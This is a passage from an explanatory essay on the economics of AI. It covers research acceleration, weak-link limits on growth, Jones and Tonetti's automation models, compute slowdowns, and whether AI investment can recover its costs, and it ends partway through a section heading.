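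Such a burst might also run short of information, because some improvements depend on what people learn by making and using things. If research needs this information, even millions of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to generate it. Research would then be limited by an input that grows with economic output rather than with computing power.

Trammell and Korinek found little sign of an acceleration in economic data up to September 2025. Growth wasn't rising, and the share of machine investment going to computers wasn't rising rapidly. These data are weak evidence against an acceleration that begins in AI research, because the theory predicts almost no warning in ordinary economic statistics. They are better evidence that machines had not yet begun to replace workers in production on a large scale.

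### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They use the idea production function with lambda set to 0.75 and beta set to 2.4. Normally, research effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology improves by 1.25 percent.

For progress to be ten times faster, research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because some of the extra work overlaps. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because ideas get harder to find ten times as quickly. Over a decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, the total has to be larger because most of the additional researchers arrive late. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort must roughly double every year, a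 1,000-fold increase over the decade. Solving the equation exactly gives about 80 years of progress at that rate. A full century of progress in the decade would require effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year.

They then allow for experiments and equipment that AI can't speed up, and raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. A simple calculation supports this figure. If thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort, equipment and physical work account for the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, a 620-fold rise in total effort requires almost 10,000 times as much thinking.

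They expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative projection, once AI can match the combined thinking of all human researchers, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. But much of this growth comes from more efficient training, which they count as a roughly proportional increase in the number of researchers. If a model trained with ten times the effective computing does much less than ten times as much useful research, the projection is too high.

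It is also possible that no amount of thinking would meet the requirement. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a case in which research depends increasingly on experiments that must be done in sequence, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technology growth from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent a year, slightly more than the tenfold increase they need. That calculation leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and they concede that the result is no longer clear when this is included. They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, partly because fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if experiments slow down others.

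Uneven progress of that kind may raise income less than it advances knowledge. A century of progress at 1.25 percent a year makes technology about 3.5 times better. Achieving the same gain in a decade means growth of about 13 percent a year, well short of the 30 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss, although extra investment would add to it. An industry can also shrink as a share of the economy when its products become cheap. American farming became much more productive during the 20th century and now accounts for less than 1 percent of output.

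## How much would the tasks AI cannot do hold growth back?

The thresholds for explosive growth assume an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 1 between AI's tasks and human ones, but most evidence suggests it is well below 1. If AI did half of today's work for free and without limit, income might rise by only a fifth or might quadruple, depending on sigma and on what the people it replaced did next. Whether growth kept speeding up after that would depend mainly on how fast AI took over the remaining tasks.

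### Weak links

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, one bad component can ruin a product however good the others are. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the theory was inspired in part by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made the rubber O-rings that sealed its joints brittle. Charles Jones calls a component that can ruin the whole product a weak link. A phone company has to design, make, market and deliver its phones, so a perfect design does little good if the factory can't keep up.

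The same logic applies within a job. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, with higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. Weak links don't have to be human, either. AI cannot create more land, and companies and governments may be slow to reorganise around AI.

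The gain from removing some of the weak links follows from the usual equation for combining tasks. Let X be the output of the tasks AI will do and H the output of all the others. Measure both so that today's quantity is 1, and let s be the share of today's costs that goes to the X tasks. Total output is then

Y = (s × X^(−k) + (1 − s) × H^(−k))^(−1/k), where k = (1 − sigma) / sigma

When sigma is below 1, k is positive, so X^(−k) shrinks towards zero as X grows. With unlimited X, only the second term remains:

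output as a multiple of today's = (1 − s)^(−sigma / (1 − sigma))

Most of this gain comes early. With sigma at 0.5 and s at 50 percent, unlimited X doubles output, but a tenfold increase in X raises it by 82 percent. After that, superhuman performance at those tasks adds little because the other tasks limit output.

### What Jones's figures assume

Published results from this formula look inconsistent because they use different values of sigma. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones said that unlimited free software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, since software is 2 percent of the economy. The formula gives that result when sigma is 0.5. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's published article in which cognitive labour makes up 50 percent of the economy's inputs. When AI replaces all of it, output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives 19 percent only if sigma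 is about 0.2, and free software would then make Americans just 0.5 percent richer.

Jones's joint work with Christopher Tonetti has changed in the same way. The January slides for their *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) use a sigma of 0.5, and unlimited cognitive work, counted as a third of the economy, raises output by 50 percent. The March version of the paper uses a sigma of 0.3, which lowers the gain to just under 20 percent.

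The software example also understates the share of the economy that free programming would affect. Jones and Tonetti take the 2 percent from the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers who work for banks or carmakers.

A more important assumption in the formula is that H stays at today's level, which means the people who used to do the X tasks stay idle. Suppose a saleswoman spends her mornings on paperwork and her afternoons visiting clients, and every sale needs both. If AI does the paperwork, she can visit clients all day and sell twice as much, but the formula assumes she takes the mornings off and sells no more than before.

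If all the freed people and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as those already there, H would rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Output would then be (1 − s)^(−1 / (1 − sigma)) times today's, a far larger increase. The table shows the increase in output under both assumptions.

| Sigma | 2 percent of costs, freed inputs idle | One-third of costs, freed inputs idle | Half of costs, freed inputs idle | Half of costs, freed inputs all reused |
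|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% | 300% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% | 1,500% |

For AI that replaces office work, the answer is probably in between. Office buildings are little use for electrical work, and a former accountant may never become a good electrician. Suppose cognitive work is a third of costs, other human work another third, and machines the rest. With a sigma of 0.3, moving every displaced worker into the other human jobs then raises the gain from 19 to 48 percent, but most of those moves would take years. Jones's figures are therefore reasonable for the period just after a sudden automation, but too low for the long run. They also leave out any effect of AI on research.

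### How low is sigma?

Economists have rarely estimated sigma between tasks directly, but they have often estimated how easily businesses replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies with an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These numbers should be upper limits for sigma between tasks, because they include two kinds of substitution. When wages rise, businesses can automate whole tasks as well as shift the balance between existing ones.

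The share of American business income that computers earn for their owners rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept multiplying and people kept finding more uses for it. If sigma were 1, the share would have held steady or risen. The fall suggests that businesses soon had more computing power than the rest of their work could use.

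That evidence is fairly strong for computers as people have used them so far. It is weaker for AI, because the share falls as computing gets cheaper and rises as computers take on new tasks. The second effect was stronger in the late 1990s and could be again if AI takes over human tasks quickly.

### How automation can leave growth unchanged

Growth can be steady if AI keeps taking over new tasks, but if it stopped, the tasks it cannot do would make growth fade. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, growth comes entirely from machines taking over more tasks, and neither people nor machines get better at a given task.

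As in research, automation raises output by freeing people to concentrate on the tasks that remain. The machines, meanwhile, have to cover more tasks, so there are fewer of them per task until businesses build more. Say that machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. Once machines do most tasks and businesses keep building enough of them, output per person grows at a rate of

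x / (1 − sigma)

The 1 − sigma appears for the same reason as in the calculation with reused workers. At a sigma of 0.3, growth of 2 percent a year requires machines to take over 1.4 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is 14 tasks a year when 1,000 remain and 1.4 a year when 100 remain.

AI could transform work and still only keep growth at its old rate. The clearest way this could happen is if AI took over tasks no faster than earlier machines did.

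Growth would speed up if AI raised x, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If AI took over half of those tasks within ten years, x would be about 7 percent and growth about 10 percent a year, provided that businesses could build the machines in time. If machines instead took over a constant number of tasks each year, x would rise as fewer tasks remained, and growth would accelerate until machines did every task. Aghion and his co-authors accept that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

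They assume a pace of automation and don't explain it. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later showed that growth can also be steady when machines keep improving. Better machines lower the share of income that goes to machine owners, because the machines' work becomes cheaper, while automation raises that share by giving machines more to do. These two effects can balance but don't have to. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, the machines' productivity depends on data. As long as tasks are complements, automation keeps advancing and outweighs the effect of cheaper machine work, so the owners' share of income rises.

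### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this process in data for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five separate industries over shorter periods. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers everything unrelated to automation, as well as people getting better at a given task. The last bracket is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year.

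The baseline calculation starts with growth in output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, which was 2.3 percent a year. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At a sigma of 0.3, the formula for steady growth converts that rate into growth of 2.4 percent a year. Subtracting this from 2.3 percent leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and machines earned about 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

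For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks businesses automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution had millions of years to improve human walking and eyesight but never selected people for solving equations. The assumption seems reasonable for calculation and typing. But if businesses often automated the tasks that were simplest to automate, even when those took little labour, automation contributed less than the estimate implies.

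The weakest part of Jones and Tonetti's analysis is its measure of automation, which comes from ChatGPT. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in various years, and averaged the answers. By this measure, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

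These answers are the basis for the estimate that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87 percent of later TFP growth. As the work that machines already did became cheaper, their share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. Further improvements in the machines would then have added almost nothing to growth.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. At a sigma of 0.1 the loss is 57 percent of TFP growth, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the method no longer shows a large gap. Automation might still have been important, but the data wouldn't prove it. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key weak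 link in their results.

Automation's contribution to growth also differs by industry. If automation had stopped advancing in 1987, later TFP growth would have been 57 percent lower for carmakers and 50 percent lower for retailers, but only 20 percent lower for computer makers. This may be why Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

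### Two simulated futures

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation leads to more automation. Research in the model uses ordinary output, so machines that make goods cheaper also make research cheaper. Research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks, so the simulations don't assume that they stay idle. For research, Jones and Tonetti set lambda to 1 and beta to 3, close to the usual estimate for the economy.

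In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

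The faster simulation has already overestimated growth. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but American output per hour has grown by only 2.2 percent a year since late 2019. If the same path started in 2026 instead, income would become infinite in about 2066.

The forecast of a small effect over the next few decades has changed much less between versions than the forecast of what happens afterwards. In January, with sigma at 0.5, the main simulation led to explosive growth and put income 19 percent above trend by 2060. In March, with sigma at 0.3, the simulation of historical patterns no longer exploded, though long after 2075 growth would approach a constant 19 percent a year. In Charles Jones's slides from May, growth in this simulation is about 0.1 percentage points higher than in March, and income in 2060 is about 15 percent above trend. The faster simulation now reaches 13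 percent growth by 2040.

In the very long run, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. But if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year by introspection. In the simulation based on historical patterns, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so we could not tell early on from growth figures which case to expect.

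Output can rise many times over even if some tasks always need people. Suppose those tasks make up 5 percent of costs and the output of all other tasks becomes unlimited. If sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, total output rises 3.6-fold when displaced workers stay idle. If they all move into the remaining human tasks, those tasks have about 13 times as many workers as now, and total output rises nearly 50-fold.

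### Weak links in research

The same problem arises inside research, where AI might speed up some steps and leave others as slow as before. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on people and machines. When AI makes some tasks cheap, the laboratory moves money to the others, so the gain follows the formula with reused inputs.

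Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research costs. At a sigma of 0.5, making all of them infinitely productive would make research only 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a telescope. If it did only half of the non-labour tasks, with infinite productivity, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

AI would make a much bigger difference if it took over human research tasks. The table assumes a sigma of 0.5 and unlimited productivity on every task that machines do. The last column uses the economy-wide beta of 3.1 to show how far technology would eventually rise above its former path.

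| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Initial speed of research | Eventual level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.3 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 5.7 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times | 25 times |

To make research ten times faster, AI therefore has to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how productive it has to be. In Benjamin Jones's example, machines have to become about 100 times more productive if AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, but only about ten times more productive if it takes over 80 percent.

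The evidence for a sigma of 0.5 comes from a study of research teams by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They found that team members' contributions were complements in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they examined, with a typical sigma of about 0.5. The study covers people working with people, and the elasticity between people and AI could be different.

The history of scientific instruments also suggests that a huge improvement in one part of research has a limited effect on the whole. A computer can solve in a minute a statistical problem that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes vastly improved on human eyesight, but astronomy and biology still require plenty of human work. These examples don't show what would happen if nearly all parts of research improved together.

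Fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, would gain far less from AI than mathematics or software. This creates what Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck", in which slow steps limit progress within each field, and the fields that improve slowly hold back the whole economy. Similarly, a cure for cancer would extend lives only until people died of heart disease or dementia instead.

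He also argues that economists and technologists may be setting the bar too high. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times higher than today, instead of about 15 times higher.

### Will AI reach the weak links sooner?

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept that weak links matter but think AI will remove them faster than past machines did. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once. Coey argues that companies would aim research at the weak links, because the rewards are greatest there.

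That incentive is real, since scarce work commands high pay. But businesses have always had it, and the historical pace of automation already reflects their efforts to automate whatever held them back. Coey's argument supports a faster forecast only if AI makes those efforts more successful, for example because one general system can learn many different jobs.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input that would grow with investment in AI. They could relieve the shortage of human labour, but only in tasks they can do. In those tasks they would resemble the very productive machines already in the model, so adding them wouldn't settle how soon AI can do the other tasks.

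His criticism of fixed parameters is more damaging. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower beta, or search more efficiently, which would raise lambda. In the simulation based on historical patterns, lowering beta from 3 to about 2.8 with the other parameters unchanged would be enough to make growth explosive, although it would accelerate very slowly at first.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that either a person or a machine does each task. Coey points out that people often use AI as a partner. If nurses and electricians with AI assistants got better at their jobs by 3 percent a year instead of 0.5, permanent weak links would eventually hold growth to about 3 percent rather than 0.5. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

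The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disagrees with Charles Jones mainly about timing. He heard Jones speak in 2026 and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He reports that the newer version of Jones and Tonetti's paper sets sigma at 0.2, but argues that the elasticity between human and machine work will no longer matter once machines can do every essential human task.

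Bayesian Investor's main evidence is the rapid growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and similar trends on other tests. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Jones and Tonetti say some work may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

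The criticism of the data is fair, but the prediction assumes that progress in computer-based tasks will extend to physical ones. He cites robots that have learned dexterous movements as evidence that better software can make up for limited hardware. Even if robots could do any human job by 2030, companies would still have to build enough of them to replace a large part of the workforce. Jones's example of self-driving cars also suggests that the last few tasks may take a long time to automate. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later humans still do most of the driving.

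In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, every kind of work is automated at the computer industry's past rate, about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, and growth still takes decades to explode. This result partly addresses the criticism that they assume AI will be like earlier technology. But if general-purpose AI and robots took over all the remaining tasks within a decade, as Bayesian Investor expects, the same model would produce much faster growth. He acknowledges this, saying that he disagrees with the inputs.

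In a survey of forecasts, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress. Two people can expect the same AI in 2030 and make very different growth forecasts, for example because one expects businesses to use it everywhere within a few years and the other expects them to run into tasks, regulations or shortages that AI can't overcome. Bayesian Investor expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but he thinks they will mostly be things like the supply of energy.

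## Would AGI earn back its rising cost?

AGI would probably be worth far more to the world than it cost to develop, but the companies that developed it might not recover their money. Competition can pass most of an invention's value to its users. Investment in AI also can't keep multiplying for long, because it would soon exceed everything the world produces.

### Profit, benefit and growth

A return on AI can mean profit for the developer, a benefit to users beyond what they pay, or growth of the whole economy. Any of these can be high while another is low.

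Suppose an AI service costs $10 a month per customer to run, and each of its million customers values it at $100 a month. A company without rivals charges $60. It earns $50 million a month before training costs, and its customers gain $40 million. Then somebody releases an equally good model that anyone can download, and the price falls to $11. The company now earns $1 million a month, and its customers gain $89 million. The total benefit is still $90 million a month, but if training cost $500 million, the company would need more than 40 years to recover it instead of ten months.

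A developer can also profit from work that barely benefits customers. Suppose a second company spends $500 million on a model that customers value at $101, and charges $60, the same price as the first company. It takes all of the first company's customers and earns $50 million a month, while customers gain only an extra $1 million. Some AI spending is probably of this kind, since each company has to match the leaders to keep its customers.

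Economic statistics can miss large benefits to users. The essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean* gives the example of a pill that prolongs life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually becomes cheap, statisticians value the growing sales at the old high price, so measured output rises a lot. If the pill is cheap from the start, it adds little to measured output and may even reduce it, because people need less health care. Trammell argues that such gaps between measured growth and prosperity matter in practice and are harder to fix than GDP's omission of free goods, which is the usual complaint.

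AI investment can also raise measured output without ever earning a return, because a data centre counts as output when a company builds it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American economic growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

### When would spending exceed world output?

The pessimistic case assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each equal step in ability costs a multiple of the last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training a leading model already takes about $500 million of computing, and the next generation may take $1 billion to $10 billion. If each step costs ten times the last, the fifth step from $500 million would cost $50 trillion, and the sixth would cost several times the world's annual output.

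Total investment follows a similar pattern. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the infrastructure for AI. Their combined spending was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. These totals include some warehouses and offices but leave out smaller AI companies. The table uses an assumed world output of $120 trillion in 2026, growing by 5 percent a year including inflation.

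| Yearly growth in AI investment | First year above 5 percent of world output | First year above all of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2028 | 2031 |
| Twofold | 2030 | 2034 |
| 44% | 2033 | 2043 |
| 25% | 2038 | 2056 |

If investment triples each year, assumptions about the size and growth of the world economy hardly change the date when investment would exceed world output. If world output were twice as large, that date would be only about eight months later. If AI raised world economic growth to 30 percent a year from 2027, the date would move from 2031 to 2033.

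Investment roughly doubled in 2026, but Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027, $1.09 trillion, is 44 percent higher than the 2026 forecast, so the slowdown may already have started. The 2026 total is about 2.4 percent of American output, compared with about 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s.

Productivity may grow too slowly to support ever larger investments in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by the economist Basil Halperin, who calls this problem "running out of GDP". AI spending can grow faster than the economy by taking up a larger share of it, but once that share levels off, spending can grow no faster than output.

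This is a strong argument about spending, but AI progress could continue even if spending slowed. Computing per dollar has been growing about 1.5-fold a year, so if AI spending grew only 5 percent a year, the computing it buys would still grow about 1.6-fold a year. Recent growth has been closer to 3.75-fold a year, so computing would grow at about a third of its recent rate, measured in logarithms.

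### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown of this kind would delay AI. They measure ability by METR's time horizon. In their model, extra computing helps directly by allowing bigger training runs. It also helps indirectly, because it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. In the long run

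growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of computing

where e is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 percent more training computing, and r is the returns to research. If e and r are constant, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. At a third of the recent growth in computing, a time horizon that used to double every seven months would take about 20 months to double.

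Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. On this path, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

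To check e, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same training methods. The time horizon rose by a fairly constant percentage for each 1 percent increase in training computing, over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The model's weak point is its assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips. The time horizon has also grown faster since 2024, although growth in the world's stock of AI chips hasn't sped up. That suggests that progress depends less on computing than the model implies, so the forecast delays may be too long.

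Growth in computing power could slow well before spending reaches a limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns after each one. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Bigger projects also take longer to build, so investors wait longer between steps.

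### Do longer tasks cost too much?

Running the most capable models may also be getting more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculated an hourly cost for AI by dividing the price of completing a task by the time a person would need to do it. He took the prices from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon rises with spending.

A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the AI models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. But costs rose steeply near the limit of a model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. A model fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, so each success there costs about twice as much as each attempt.

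Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that part of the rise in time horizons comes from unsustainable spending, and expects practical use of AI to fall increasingly behind the headline trend. He notes that his analysis covers few models and has no fitted trend lines, and that METR's figures for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

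The delay before a new ability becomes practical to use depends on how fast its price falls. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Altman estimates, o3's hourly cost would drop from $350 to below the engineer's $120 in less than six months. Ord's prediction that the delay will keep growing therefore holds only if the hourly cost of the newest abilities rises faster than the price of older ones falls.

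Longer tasks may also be worth more per hour. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* finds it implausible that an AI that can do tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, as it would be if its work were simply valued at an engineer's hourly wage. For example, an AI that works only an hour at a time needs somebody to divide up a project, check each piece and put the pieces together. An AI that can do the whole project saves that work as well.

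### Train once, run many times

The optimistic case relies on the fact that a company can train an AI model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas it has to educate each employee separately. Epoch AI calls this advantage "train once, deploy many" and argues that it gives increasing returns, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output.

If T is the computing used to train a model and I is the computing used to run it, Epoch AI's formula is

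output is proportional to I × T^c

Doubling I, the computing used to run AGI, allows twice as many copies to run. Doubling T, the computing used to train it, gives a better model, which needs less computing for the same work. The exponent c measures how much computing a developer can save in running the model by training it more. Epoch AI estimates c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computing doubles the number of copies and makes each copy twice as productive, so output rises fourfold.

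The trade-off holds only over a limited range, typically a few orders of magnitude. It must eventually stop for any given task, because even a perfect model needs some minimum amount of computing to do the task.

The calculation also assumes that prices stay the same. If AI companies produce four times as much, they may have to cut their prices to sell it. Doubling the computing doubles their costs, so they come out ahead only if revenue at least doubles, which means the price can fall by no more than half. Each 1 percent fall in price therefore has to increase the amount sold by at least 2 percent. Demand could be that responsive, since AI has so many potential uses, but increasing returns in production don't guarantee it.

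### Is each step worth more than it costs?

Altman makes a stronger claim in *Three Observations* (2025). He accepts that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, but says that the value of each equal gain in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Suppose the first step costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion, and each later step costs ten times as much as the last. If the value only triples each time, the second step costs $10 billion and is worth $30 billion, but the third costs $100 billion and is worth $90 billion, so it loses money. For investment to keep paying off indefinitely, the value must eventually rise at least tenfold with each step. Super-exponential growth would reach that rate at some point, but perhaps only after investors had run out of money.

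Altman gives no measurements, but Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough way to test the claim. Using a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, they calculate that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of an AI. Each point takes 17 percent more training computing. Value therefore grows about as fast as training computing at the low end of the range and about twice as fast at the high end, which corresponds to a c of between 1 and 2 in Epoch AI's formula.

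These figures suggest that bigger training runs can be worthwhile, though they show value growing no faster than exponentially. They are uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues had to combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. They also measure value in AI labour, which is worth less money per unit as it becomes abundant.

Even if Altman is right about the value, developers may not receive it. He suggests in the same essay that AI may be like the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about the companies that make it. That would be good for users, but it would weaken the case for investing ever larger sums in AI companies.

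### How quickly does a model lose its value?

A developer has little time to recover training costs if the price of a model's abilities falls tenfold a year, Altman's figure. If running costs fall in step and customers use the model as much as before, its total earnings will equal about five months of earnings at the launch rate. To recover $1 billion of training costs, it has to start out earning $2.3 billion a year, net of running costs. If customers triple their use each year, $1.2 billion a year is enough.

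The price of using AI has sometimes fallen even faster. Altman reports that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If prices fall tenfold a year, a company that sells the same abilities has to sell 30 times as much to triple its revenue in a year. Developers can partly avoid this by introducing better models at higher prices, but then they have to keep paying to develop them.

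Rivals can catch up cheaply too. MIRI estimates catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model a year later for roughly $17 million to $63 million. If the rival let anyone download its model, the original developer could charge little more than the cost of running the model. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that downloadable models have continued to become more capable.

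When a model becomes outdated, its developers keep their staff, their data and much of what they learned, and their chips can run other models. But the chips lose value quickly. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* cites an estimate that training hardware loses all its value for training in about eight and a half months, although companies can still use it to run models. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), contrasts data centres with railways, which stay useful for a century.

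### Revenue and debt

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. Current revenue figures are rough. The technology investor Elad Gil, in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, reports rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic were each bringing in revenue at a rate of about $30 billion a year in 2026. He puts all AI revenue, including cloud computing and other services, at 0.25 to 0.5 percent of American output, or $75 billion to $150 billion.

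The five big companies would need about $151 billion a year to recover the $755 billion of investment in 2026 over five years, not counting electricity, staff or any return to investors. That is about as much as Gil's highest estimate of all AI revenue, and it covers only one year of investment. But part of the investment serves other businesses, and AI revenue would reach $225 billion to $450 billion within a year if it tripled again.

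Wachter and Wachter assume that companies expect their investments at least to break even. They calculate that the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the spending planned through 2027. That alone would add a cumulative 5 percentage points or so to American growth by 2030. If further productivity gains of the same size followed, the total could reach 58 points, and AI could make up 39 percent of the economy.

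This is a useful estimate of what companies' spending implies about their expectations, but it isn't evidence that those expectations are right. Companies may also invest to avoid losing customers to each other, even if the industry as a whole would do better to spend less.

The companies increasingly rely on borrowed money. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that AI-related bonds from the largest data-centre companies will more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. According to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, these companies' debts and other commitments, some of them off their balance sheets, exceed $4 trillion. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also guarantees some obligations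 of other companies in the industry.

In its November report, the Bank of England calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* adds that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls, and depended heavily on AI delivering the expected profits. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be pushing up global interest rates, which would raise the revenue AI projects need to break even.

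Investors respond to the profits they expect rather than to the benefits users receive, so investment could fall even if AI were creating value. Such a fall would slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue disappoints, and that further gains would then depend more on better algorithms.

### What AGI could earn

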